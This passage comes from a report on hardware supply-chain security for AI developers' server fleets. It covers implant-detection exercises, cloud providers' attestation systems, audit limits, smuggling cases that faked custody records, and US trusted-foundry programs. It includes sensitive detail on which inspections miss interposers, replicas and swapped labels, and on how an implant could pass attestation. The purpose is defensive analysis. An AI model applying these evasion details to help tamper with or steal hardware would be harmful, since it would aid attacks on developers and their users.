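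| Older signed firmware | Attestation or version inventory | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Unlisted network card | Comparison with purchase records | 9 of 10 | 55–100% |
| Device that sends messages | Network monitoring | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| Dummy memory interposer | Looking inside the server | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. The ranges are wide because ten devices is a small sample. Even if staff found all ten, they could still miss almost a third of such firmware changes in the long run. To show with 95 percent confidence that staff find at least 95 percent of one kind of device, the organizers would have to plant 59 and the staff would have to find every one.

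This exercise would still be useful. Three interposers out of ten is a poor result under any interpretation, and the developer could respond by having technicians photograph every server's memory slots on arrival, then repeat the exercise to see whether the photographs helped.

The exercise's results are harder to apply to real implants. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that its cluster contains an implant, then inspects every server and finds nothing. If the inspection would catch 90 percent of real implants, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But if a state designed its implant to get past the inspection and the developer would catch it only 5 percent of the time, the chance is still about 9.5 percent. The exercise can measure the detection rate for devices like the planted ones, but nobody outside the attacking agency knows the rate for an implant designed to evade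 inspection.

The organizers could make a test device more realistic by hiding it inside an ordinary-looking component, or by giving it a radio, as in the NSA's IRONCHEF tool, so that it never uses the developer's network. But they are unlikely to match an agency that has worked on such devices for decades, and they can't legally or practically plant a Trojan in a finished accelerator.

The exercise also produces a list of which checks work and which don't. A state with a source among the developer's staff could use that list to design an implant that passes inspection, much as Mossad did with Hezbollah's pagers. The organizers should therefore tell technicians the lessons that apply to their own work and share the full results with only a handful of people.

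## What AI developers know about their cloud providers' hardware

The tests described so far require taking a server out of service and opening it. Most leading AI developers rent at least part of their computing, and the provider decides whether those servers can be tested this way. Developers learn about rented hardware mainly from what the provider chooses to tell them.

### Who runs the machines

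Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement and, since it filed to sell shares in October 2026, one of the best documented. It calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, but it also trains Claude on Google's TPUs and on Nvidia GPUs. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* reports that the TPUs it rents from Google Cloud are in Google's own data centers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the filing that Anthropic also uses Microsoft's cloud and has agreed on up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the GPUs.

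Anthropic's software assigns work to chips across these providers, so copies of the same model may be on machines that belong to several companies. A tester would need evidence from all of them, because a thief could steal the model from the least careful one.

The filing also describes Anthropic Direct, a plan to depend less on the big cloud companies. Partners will find the land and power, manage the buildings, and lease the computing to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years. Anthropic may not own the chips either. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter article based on other companies' filings, reports that a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

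Anthropic (2025) had earlier announced $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, thinks Fluidstack installs and runs the accelerators there, but marks this with a question mark. Whoever installs a server has the best chance to inspect it before it goes into use. The only tenant of a site can probably negotiate more access than one of a cloud provider's many customers, but the companies haven't said whether Anthropic did so.

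Google DeepMind is the simplest case because its parent company, Google, designs its TPUs and server boards and runs most of its data centers. Google also keeps some servers in other companies' buildings, where Google Cloud (2024) says it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks. xAI is now part of SpaceX. Meta designs many of its own servers and runs most of its own data centers. OpenAI trains mostly on machines run by Microsoft, Oracle and other providers. Its Stargate project is a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, according to *Anthropic's $50 Billion Data Center Plan*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, but a share in the venture doesn't by itself give OpenAI the right to open a server.

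| Developer | Who runs its training machines | Who could open a server |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent company | SpaceX |
| Meta | Mostly Meta | Meta, except where it rents |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and others | The provider, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | The provider, unless the contract says otherwise |

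Opening a server is also much less useful without knowing what should be inside. Meta and SpaceX buy most of their accelerators from Nvidia, so they lack the design files that the Bochum searchers used. Google has the design files for its TPUs, although other companies manufacture the chips.

### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft describe

Google is unusually open about the threat. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists malicious firmware "interdicted in transit" among the attacks Google designed its servers to resist. The main defense is Titan, a security chip that sits between the memory that stores the start-up firmware and the parts that run it, including the BMC. If someone has rewritten that memory, or replaced it during shipping, Titan reports a measurement that doesn't match the expected one. Google's management system should then keep the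 machine out of production.

Google adds a second root of trust, Caliptra, inside the processors and accelerators. An implant on the board can interfere with the wires that lead to a separate security chip, but a circuit inside the same piece of silicon is much harder to interfere with. Google also leaves out connectors and debugging ports that an attacker could use to attach a device.

These are strong defenses against altered firmware and make many board implants harder to use, but, like other forms of attestation, they can't rule out a chip Trojan. Google doesn't say how many machines have failed the check, or whether it opens a sample of new servers to look for added parts.

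Amazon's equivalent is Nitro, a set of cards and chips that separate a server's management from the customer's work. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the start-up sequence. A card called the Nitro Controller first checks its own firmware, then the firmware of the main board and the BMC. The Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset until these checks are done. If the controller finds a change in its own system software, the server goes out of service before it runs any customer's work.

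Amazon's account starts when the machine powers on and doesn't mention searching for added devices that leave the firmware unchanged. According to the Uptime Institute, a data-center research organization, Amazon buys some servers from Dell and HPE and has contract manufacturers, usually in Asia, build the ones it designs.

Microsoft's Azure cloud uses Cerberus, a security design that the company published in 2017, to check BMC firmware and stop malware from surviving there. Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, described Cerberus in a 2022 post that also announced Caliptra, a joint project with AMD, Google and Nvidia. Chipmakers can build Caliptra into their own products. Its design is open source, so anyone can look for mistakes in it, but reading the design doesn't show that a factory built the circuit unchanged.

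In the same post, Microsoft and its partners presented a way to encrypt the connection between a server's processor and its separate security chip. This is meant to stop interposers, the kind of device that researchers later used on memory modules. The big providers clearly take physical attacks seriously, and they probably do more than they publish. But customers can't rely on undisclosed checks, because they can't tell whether those checks exist.

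### Apple's checks on its own servers

The fullest public account of hardware checks on AI servers comes from Apple, which doesn't rent its servers out. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed the servers around its own chips, and in October 2025 it began shipping some of the servers from a factory in Houston, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

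Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes how the company checks its servers for tampering. During manufacturing, staff record every component of a server and take high-resolution images. They then seal the case and activate a switch that detects if it is opened. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for a key inside its chip. Customers' devices send data only to servers that have this certificate.

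This is close to an ideal defense against interdiction, because each server serves as its own golden sample. Someone who opened the crate and soldered on a part would have to defeat the switch and make the board match its earlier image. Like any golden sample, the images are less useful against tampering at the factory.

An accounting firm examined part of this process and concluded that the controls for admitting new servers worked effectively from May 2025 to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). Each server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and no employee can approve one alone. Apple runs the checks with a software toolkit that can handle thousands of servers at a time or repeat a single check on one server, so an auditor can redo a check instead of relying on a record that it was done.

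The auditors' opinion has limits that matter for state attacks. The auditors did not examine physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which run some of the buildings. Apple reads those companies' own audit reports instead. The auditors also noted that controls like Apple's may fail against weaknesses in a manufacturer's design, a breakdown at a supplier, or persistent attackers with advanced technical means who target the company. A state that tampers with servers could use all three. Under a notice at the front, only Apple, members of its research program and its business customers may rely on the report, so an outside tester can read it but is not supposed to rely on it.

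Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might get an altered server past the checks. Its system therefore hides who sent each request and encrypts it for only a small group of servers, which makes it very hard to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine. An AI developer can't protect model weights this way, because a group of servers that runs the model needs all the weights. One altered server among thousands might expose the developer's whole model, rather than the small share of users it would expose at Apple.

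### What passes down the contract

Companies usually answer a customer's questions about security with an audit report. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. SOC 3, the type Apple published, is a shorter version for a wider audience. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing security risks, within a scope the company defines.

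Nearly every company relies on suppliers for part of its service, but audits often don't cover them fully. Under the "carve-out" method, the audit report describes the controls a supplier should have, but the auditor doesn't test them, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses Amazon for hosting. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the auditor gave an opinion on the design of METR's controls, assuming that Amazon's controls worked as they should.

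A customer can follow the chain one step further by downloading AWS's own SOC reports. Amazon in turn relies on chipmakers, factories and carriers. Auditors may check that Amazon assesses the risks from its vendors, but that doesn't require anyone to open a server, so every report in the chain can be accurate even if nobody has looked for an implant.

Cloud contracts divide the work in the same way, under what the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides servers among customers, and each customer looks after what it runs on them. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says customers "inherit" Amazon's practices. This suits most companies, which have neither the staff nor the wish to inspect servers. An AI developer worried about attacks by states also needs evidence that the hardware is secure, and standard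 terms provide little.

In late 2022, Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the architecture of its Nitro System, according to Redford (2023) in *Public Report*. The review focused on Amazon's claims about the interfaces its systems use to manage servers. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, presents the result as support for Amazon's promises to customers. The review is reasonable evidence about the design, but it can't show whether a delivered server matches that design.

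Providers also pay for reviews of their suppliers' firmware, but customers rarely see the results. Russinovich and Kelly (2023) acknowledge in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that these have usually stayed with the data-center company that ordered the review. Microsoft and Google started the OCP-SAFE program so that everyone could read at least a short version of the results.

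| Question about a rented server | Provider's description | Outside audit or review | Customer's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it running approved firmware? | Detailed | Design reviews | Attestation, where the service offers it |
| Has anyone opened it since it left the factory? | Little, except from Apple | Apple's own servers only | None without physical access |
| Does the board contain an extra part? | Little, except from Apple | Rarely in public | None without physical access |
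| Does the chip match its design? | General statements about vendors | None in public | None |

### What a large customer can demand

A customer that spends billions of dollars can negotiate more than a cloud provider's standard terms. For example, Apple announced in June 2026 that some of its AI work would run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two conditions that go beyond ordinary cloud service. Apple keeps its own append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved, so nobody can quietly change or delete an entry. It also requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data, so an attacker who corrupts one vendor's root of trust still has to defeat the other's.

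The ledger would keep out unlisted machines but not a listed server that someone had altered. The processor lists that some operators now use against TEE.fail have the same limit. Apple images its own servers before they are sealed, but it hasn't said that it does the same with Google's. InfoQ (2026) writes that no other cloud customer tracks its provider's hardware so independently. That is hard to verify because cloud contracts are mostly private, but no AI developer has described anything similar.

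In principle, a developer of Anthropic's size could ask for the same two conditions, and for more:

- servers that no other customer uses, with a list of their serial numbers
- custody records for each delivery
- prompt warning of any suspected tampering
- the right to have its own staff or a tester open a sample of machines

The provider can prove some of its claims about the hardware. A tester can compare a serial number in the contract with an attestation, or examine an open case. The developer has to take other claims on trust, however the contract is worded, such as how the chip factory guards its masks or whether someone has copied a vendor's signing key. Often the provider doesn't know either, because it received the same assurances from its own suppliers.

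Competition makes these negotiations harder. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that they may "gain insight" into its business through the computing it buys from them. Providers also have a competitive reason not to show Anthropic's engineers the inside of their custom servers. An independent tester bound by confidentiality to both sides might be easier to accept, though the provider would still have to agree.

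Timing is another problem. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The first notice could come in January 2027, so a tester who spent the winter examining those servers might finish about when Anthropic stopped using them.

### Which attackers the developers plan for

Developers' safety policies give some idea of how much hardware assurance they think they need. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a security standard for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically. It also required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's data center. Interdiction is nearly always a state operation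 against a chosen target, so a developer could meet this standard without any protection against interdiction.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale, depending on what a model can do. An SL4 attacker could well tamper with a shipment, so the framework covered stronger attackers than Anthropic's standard did. It did not recommend SL5, the level that covers the top-priority operations behind most fears about altered chips.

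Both companies have since revised these documents, so they show what the companies promised in 2025, not necessarily what they do now. The limits were reasonable at the time because RAND had judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and it is better to state which attackers a standard excludes than to imply that it covers all of them. But a tester can't treat compliance with such a policy as evidence about implants.

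### Reasons to trust the provider, and reasons not to

A developer has good reasons to leave hardware security to a large provider. No AI developer that rents its machines has an equivalent of Titan or Nitro, and building one would take years. The big providers employ more hardware security specialists than a developer could hire, and they buy enough hardware that suppliers have to answer their questions. They also have a lot to lose, since proof that a state had altered their servers would alarm every customer.

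In an ordinary cloud, the provider's size also makes it hard for an attacker to target a particular customer. Google Cloud describes tens of thousands of similar machines that many customers share, so a government that altered one crate of hardware would probably reach the wrong customer. Large AI clusters lose much of this protection. The Fluidstack sites are custom built for Anthropic, which announced the U.S. states they are in, so an interdiction team that finds a crate addressed to one of them knows the hardware will run Anthropic's models.

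The providers' size also means that one failure can affect everyone who relies on them. A flaw in Titan could affect Google's whole fleet, and a mistake in Caliptra could reappear in chips from several supposedly independent companies. Apple's demand for two roots of trust helps only if the two don't share a design. Large security teams don't stop every insider either. Thiergart says an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Such documents would be useful to someone planning to alter a chip.

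A developer can also learn little about the newer cloud companies from the big providers' record. Lambda, for example, describes cameras with at least 90 days of recordings, badge and biometric checks, and access limited to its own staff and the data center's. These measures help against an intruder in the building, but not against a server altered before it arrived. Newer companies generally buy complete servers instead of designing them, so they depend on the manufacturer's root of trust. In January 2026, Supermicro was still repairing the update check on boards for Nvidia's newest accelerators.

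AI developers are nevertheless moving toward such companies to get more computing and rely less on their competitors. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was discussing a direct lease of up to one gigawatt from a data center developer controlled by the investment firm Apollo. The lease could improve hardware security if Anthropic uses its position as tenant to inspect deliveries itself. If it leaves inspection to the operator, it will have given up the checks Google or Amazon runs when servers start up, and may get only physical security at the building in return.

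## Server assembly and components outside a tester's reach

Many companies handle a server before a tenant can inspect it, even if the tenant opens every crate on arrival. The parts come from factories in at least six countries, and a tester working for an AI developer usually has no right to enter any of them.

### Where the parts come from

Accelerator production is the most concentrated. In 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) still describes advanced chips as mostly made there. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and a year later it and Nvidia presented the plant's first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. The wafers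 still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a chip made in Arizona could cross the Pacific twice before reaching a data center in Texas.

The fast memory inside an accelerator's package comes mainly from South Korea. The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that the Korean company SK Hynix shipped 62 percent of it in the second quarter of 2025.

Taiwanese contract manufacturers assemble many of the servers in plants in several countries. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that two of these manufacturers, Foxconn and Wistron, would build its AI machines in Texas.

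| Part or step | Main locations | Some of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | Taiwan, some in Arizona | TSMC |
| Accelerator packaging | Taiwan | TSMC |
| Fast memory | South Korea, some in Taiwan and Japan | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, Southeast Asia, US | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron |
| Bare circuit boards | China, Taiwan | Victory Giant |
| Power supplies | China, Thailand, Taiwan | Delta Electronics |
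| Cables and connectors | China and many other countries | Amphenol, Luxshare |
| Optical transceivers | China, Thailand | Innolight, Eoptolink |

China dominates the lower half of the table. It makes more than half of the world's circuit boards by value, and the market research firm LightCounting ranked the Chinese company Innolight as the largest maker of optical transceivers in 2023. Innolight also has a factory in Thailand, so the country on a part's label doesn't show who owns the plant.

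These parts carry different risks. A transceiver has its own controller and handles the traffic between servers. A power supply answers queries from the BMC, which Moore identified as a possible way to attack it. A bare circuit board contains no computer, although someone at the board factory could bury a chip between its layers, as Bloomberg's sources described. Cables are mostly passive, but the NSA's catalog showed that a plug has room for a radio.

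### What keeps a tester out of the factories

The AI developer has a contract with a cloud provider or a server vendor. The vendor has one with a contract manufacturer, which buys boards from another company, which buys components from others. Any right to inspect ends at the first company unless each contract passes it on. Companies often don't know who is further down the chain. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department reported that about half of the companies it had surveyed about older types of chips did not know where their chips came from.

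A developer that spends billions can insist that the vendor name its suppliers and get the developer's tester into the assembly plant. It will have much less success with a maker of voltage regulators that has thousands of customers and no reason to give one customer's tester access. A hyperscaler that designs its own boards is in a better position because it chooses many of the components.

Trade secrets are easier to negotiate around. Contract manufacturers build servers for competing customers under one roof, so a visitor might see a rival's unreleased machine. The developer can sign a confidentiality agreement or pay for a separate production line. Secrecy is harder to negotiate around at chip factories. Since 2022, Taiwan has imposed special criminal penalties for passing its key technologies to foreigners, and the protected list includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometers and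 below. A tester could perhaps tour such a factory, but would be unlikely to leave with the records needed to judge whether someone had edited a mask.

Factories also usually know when auditors are coming, so an employee who adds a part to selected boards can stop on the day of the audit. Unannounced visits would help, and a permanent inspector at the plant would help more. Both are ordinary contract terms, and large electronics companies already station quality engineers at their suppliers.

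Manufacturers substitute components and move work between lines from one week to the next, so a clean audit in March is weak evidence about servers built in June. The developer would do better to collect evidence about each machine. Its contract could require the manufacturer to photograph every board before closing the case, as Apple does with its own servers, and to report every substitution. The tester should receive the photographs before the server ships, because otherwise someone who replaced the hardware could replace the photographs too.

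None of this overrides foreign law. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to documents and data related to national security, without defining them clearly. Earlier that year the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five local employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for unapproved investigations. A tester who asked a board factory in Guangdong for its access logs and customer lists could face similar trouble, and local staff would bear most of the risk.

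China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organizations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. A Chinese supplier may therefore be unable to honor a contract that requires it to report tampering if its own government did the tampering. Only governments could negotiate a way around this, and Beijing has little reason to admit inspectors who are looking for its spies. The other option is to buy the part outside China.

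### What smugglers did to custody records

A tester who can't enter the factory will have to rely more on records of who held each server and when. Several 2026 prosecutions over smuggling AI servers to China concern false records of this kind. Nobody in them is accused of adding an implant, but the methods prosecutors describe would also defeat many of the checks a buyer might use to establish custody.

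In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, as summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

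The manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly helped control what auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

| Record or check | What it appeared to confirm | What prosecutors allege |
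|---|---|---|
| End-user documents | Company-1 would keep the servers | The real customers were in China |
| Lease agreements | Company-1 had room to run them | The leases were false |
| Manufacturer's audit, August 2025 | The servers were in a warehouse | The machines there were non-working replicas |
| Labels and serial numbers | These were the servers sold | Sun and a broker had moved stickers with a hair dryer |
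| Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | The servers had stayed in Southeast Asia | They had already gone to China |

Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of replicas and that Company-1 used some of them for both the August audit and the December inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the replicas. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

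Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but not every detail in the table. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

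If the allegations are true, the inspections missed a deception that a fairly basic check would have exposed. A replica that doesn't work can't produce an attestation, so an inspector could have uncovered the deception within an hour or so by picking ten machines and having them switched on. Interdiction is harder to catch this way because the altered server works, carries its own serial number and may pass attestation. The invoice, stickers and delivery receipt can also be genuine, since the right machine reached the right customer. To detect the tampering, the developer would need evidence of where the crate was at each moment and whether anyone opened it.

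The alleged repacking would also have given anyone at that stage a chance to add an implant, because a logistics company handled the servers outside the manufacturer's control before sending them on in different boxes. An American developer that orders directly from the manufacturer shouldn't have such a stop on its route, but it should check, especially if servers built in the United States travel through Asia first.

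The other cases involve similar paperwork. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small California computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a prosecutor said Lui had used "false paperwork and shipments through third countries". *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds that the documents allegedly named permitted users and destinations. Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months of 2024, according to the indictment. Shipping companies normally move goods for a fee and don't buy them, so a check of bank records might have raised suspicions that the export papers did not.

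In an earlier case, Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston company, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawfully exporting Nvidia accelerators, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors allege that his network's warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", as reported in Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). The private key inside the chip identifies an accelerator more reliably than a label because it is much harder to replace.

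Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager who, they say, was responsible for authorizing the release of B300 accelerators. Company staff are supposed to visit customers who buy more than eight high-end AI servers. Prosecutors allege that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia. Another eight, the most a customer can buy without a visit, went through a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan, according to AP, though the number may be a coincidence. A further 56 servers never left Taiwan.

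Company checks sometimes work. A criminal complaint in another US case describes an attempt to buy 750 servers in the names of Thai companies. Nvidia and Supermicro reported it to law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal, and the purchases apparently fell through. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, nevertheless argued in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) that the Supermicro case exposed those limits. That argument is strong for smuggling, where a seller profits from not looking closely, but weaker for implants, because a manufacturer gains nothing from having a foreign state tamper with its servers. In both cases, a tester should compare records from several sources, such as carriers, warehouse cameras and banks, because a corrupt salesperson can't easily alter all of them.

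### The proposal to move sourcing out of China

Because testers can't enter these factories, IAPS proposes using fewer of those in China. The Commerce Department would first work with the departments of Defense and Homeland Security to map the supply chains of AI data centers. It would then discourage companies from buying the Chinese parts it had identified. It could do this with a rule under its powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which let it restrict transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. It could also attach conditions to export licenses, including the authorizations that allow approved foreign data centers to receive American chips without a license for each shipment. Those conditions would cover data centers abroad, where IAPS expects many to be built because energy and permits are scarce in the West.

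IAPS's reasons for moving the supply chains are that Chinese parts create an opportunity for tampering and that Beijing could cut off the supply in a dispute. The second reason would apply even if nobody had ever tampered with a transceiver.

The US government has endorsed some of this as a goal but made much less of it mandatory. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI infrastructure to be free of adversaries' technology, including relevant hardware. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to stop approving new devices that contain certain components from companies on its list of security threats, such as Huawei and ZTE. Innolight and most other suppliers of parts for AI servers were not on that list. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved planned restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to US data centers, ahead of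 a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Bans on federal agencies' purchases don't apply to private AI developers.

Time is the most obvious problem with relocation. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later. Commerce's January 2025 rule on connected cars, issued under its ICTS powers, gives manufacturers until model year 2030 to remove the Chinese hardware it covers. AI developers will have built and replaced several clusters by then. Simpler parts can move faster. An operator can swap a transceiver for one from another supplier, so transceivers would be a sensible place to start.

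Moving production is also expensive. By March 2025 TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona, and that covers only its own part of the supply chain. Factories for boards and cables cost far less, but Chinese suppliers sell these parts in large volumes at low prices. A developer that paid more to buy elsewhere would have higher costs than its competitors, which is a reason for a rule that applies to all developers. IAPS also points out that security features are easier and cheaper to include when a data center is built than to add later.

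The strongest objection to using country of origin as a test is that equipment can be altered after it leaves the factory. The NSA's own newsletter describes the agency doing this to network equipment, apparently including American brands. A server assembled in Houston could pass any rule on origin and still be opened in a warehouse on the way to its buyer. Chinese-owned plants in Thailand are a further problem, because a rule based on location would miss them and one based on ownership would be harder to enforce. IAPS concedes that products made outside China may be susceptible.

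Relocation would still make an attack at the factory harder for China. Its intelligence services can order a board maker in Huizhou to cooperate, but in Texas they would have to recruit or plant someone and risk that person being caught. American courts could also enforce a tester's right to enter the Texas factory.

Mapping would help a tester sooner than moving production would, and it costs far less. If the map showed which of a developer's servers contain boards from a suspect factory, the tester could concentrate on those servers. Shipping records can similarly narrow the search to servers that passed through a particular warehouse.

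## US trusted-supplier and supply-chain risk programs

The US government did not control most of the factories that made chips for its weapons, just as AI developers today do not control most of the factories that make their servers. For more than twenty years it has accredited factories, banned suppliers by law and examined equipment in its own laboratories, but only the laboratories check the equipment itself for tampering.

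### Accreditation of people and processes

In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for secure access to chips for weapons, intelligence and communication systems. The Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program in 2004, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The program began with one manufacturer, IBM. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, has since accredited other companies for individual steps, such as design, mask making, packaging or testing.

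The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* page defines trust as confidence based on assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. Accredited suppliers must document the chain of custody and prevent tampering and reverse engineering. They also need security clearances for their buildings and staff, according to the Government Accountability Office's 2015 testimony *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*.

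Accreditation makes it harder for a foreign agent to get near the masks, but the agency's description doesn't mention searching finished chips for Trojans. Restricting access helps where inspection is weakest. For example, look-alike cells swapped in by a factory employee might go undetected under a microscope, but the employee would first have to pass a background check. A cleared employee can still turn against their employer, as Snowden did, and the factory would stay accredited until somebody noticed.

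GAO counted 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014. By September 2024 there were 83, as Chen and Shen reported in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*. These totals are a poor measure of access to advanced chips, because in 2014 only IBM, of the 64 suppliers, offered the leading-edge technology the Pentagon needed.

### The sale of IBM's factories

IBM announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, and the transfer was complete by July 2015. This left the Pentagon's only trusted source of advanced chips under foreign ownership, and GAO called the Pentagon's future access to such chips uncertain. An advisory board had warned about the lack of a long-term plan ten years earlier, and the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies found that there was still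 no plan for losing the source. Nothing suggests that the change of ownership led anyone to tamper with a chip.

The Pentagon kept buying from the same factories. It later awarded GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. One former IBM plant, in East Fishkill, New York, has since passed to the chipmaker onsemi, which had to earn its own accreditation in October 2024. An AI developer that relied on an accredited factory would be just as exposed to a sale and would have less influence over it than the Pentagon had.

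### Why the program doesn't cover AI accelerators

The program fell behind the industry. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the government was working with one factory, which was limited to the 32 nm generation and older. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts the limit at 90 nm. It says that the Pentagon would have had to start around 2018 to build its own AI supercomputer, and that its security rules would have forced it to use 90 nm chips. The sources may be counting different services, but either limit would have ruled out a competitive chip, because Nvidia's leading accelerator was already made on a 12 nm process in 2017.

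The Pentagon has since accredited GlobalFoundries' newer plant in Malta, New York. The plant's most advanced process is 12 nm because the company stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4 nm-class process. In 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the military in a secure part of its factories. That award may close the gap for military chips, but it doesn't cover accelerators that TSMC makes.

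The gap exists mainly because the Pentagon buys too few chips. Developing a modern chip can cost up to a billion dollars, and the National Academies write that even raising an order from 10,000 units to 100,000 would not justify the expense. Leading chip companies sometimes avoid defense business.

AI developers and cloud providers don't have this problem, because Nvidia sells millions of accelerators. A program for AI chips would instead have trouble getting factory workers cleared. US security clearances are limited to American citizens, with rare exceptions, and most of the people who handle Nvidia's wafers and packages are in Taiwan.

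According to the Defense Microelectronics Activity, the Pentagon must use accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use, so the requirement doesn't cover off-the-shelf GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues write in the SL5 draft that private companies can't use the trusted-supplier program unless they do contract work for the government.

### Measurements in place of accreditation

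Accreditation limits the Pentagon to factories that agree to its conditions, so it looked for a way to use others. Merritt described work in 2017 on technologies that would turn any factory into a trusted source, giving the military access to several advanced plants by 2019. The Pentagon later called this approach quantifiable assurance. Its engineers would collect evidence throughout a chip's design and production, such as layout checks, factory process data, electrical tests and images of sample chips. They would then use it to estimate how likely it was that someone had altered the chip.

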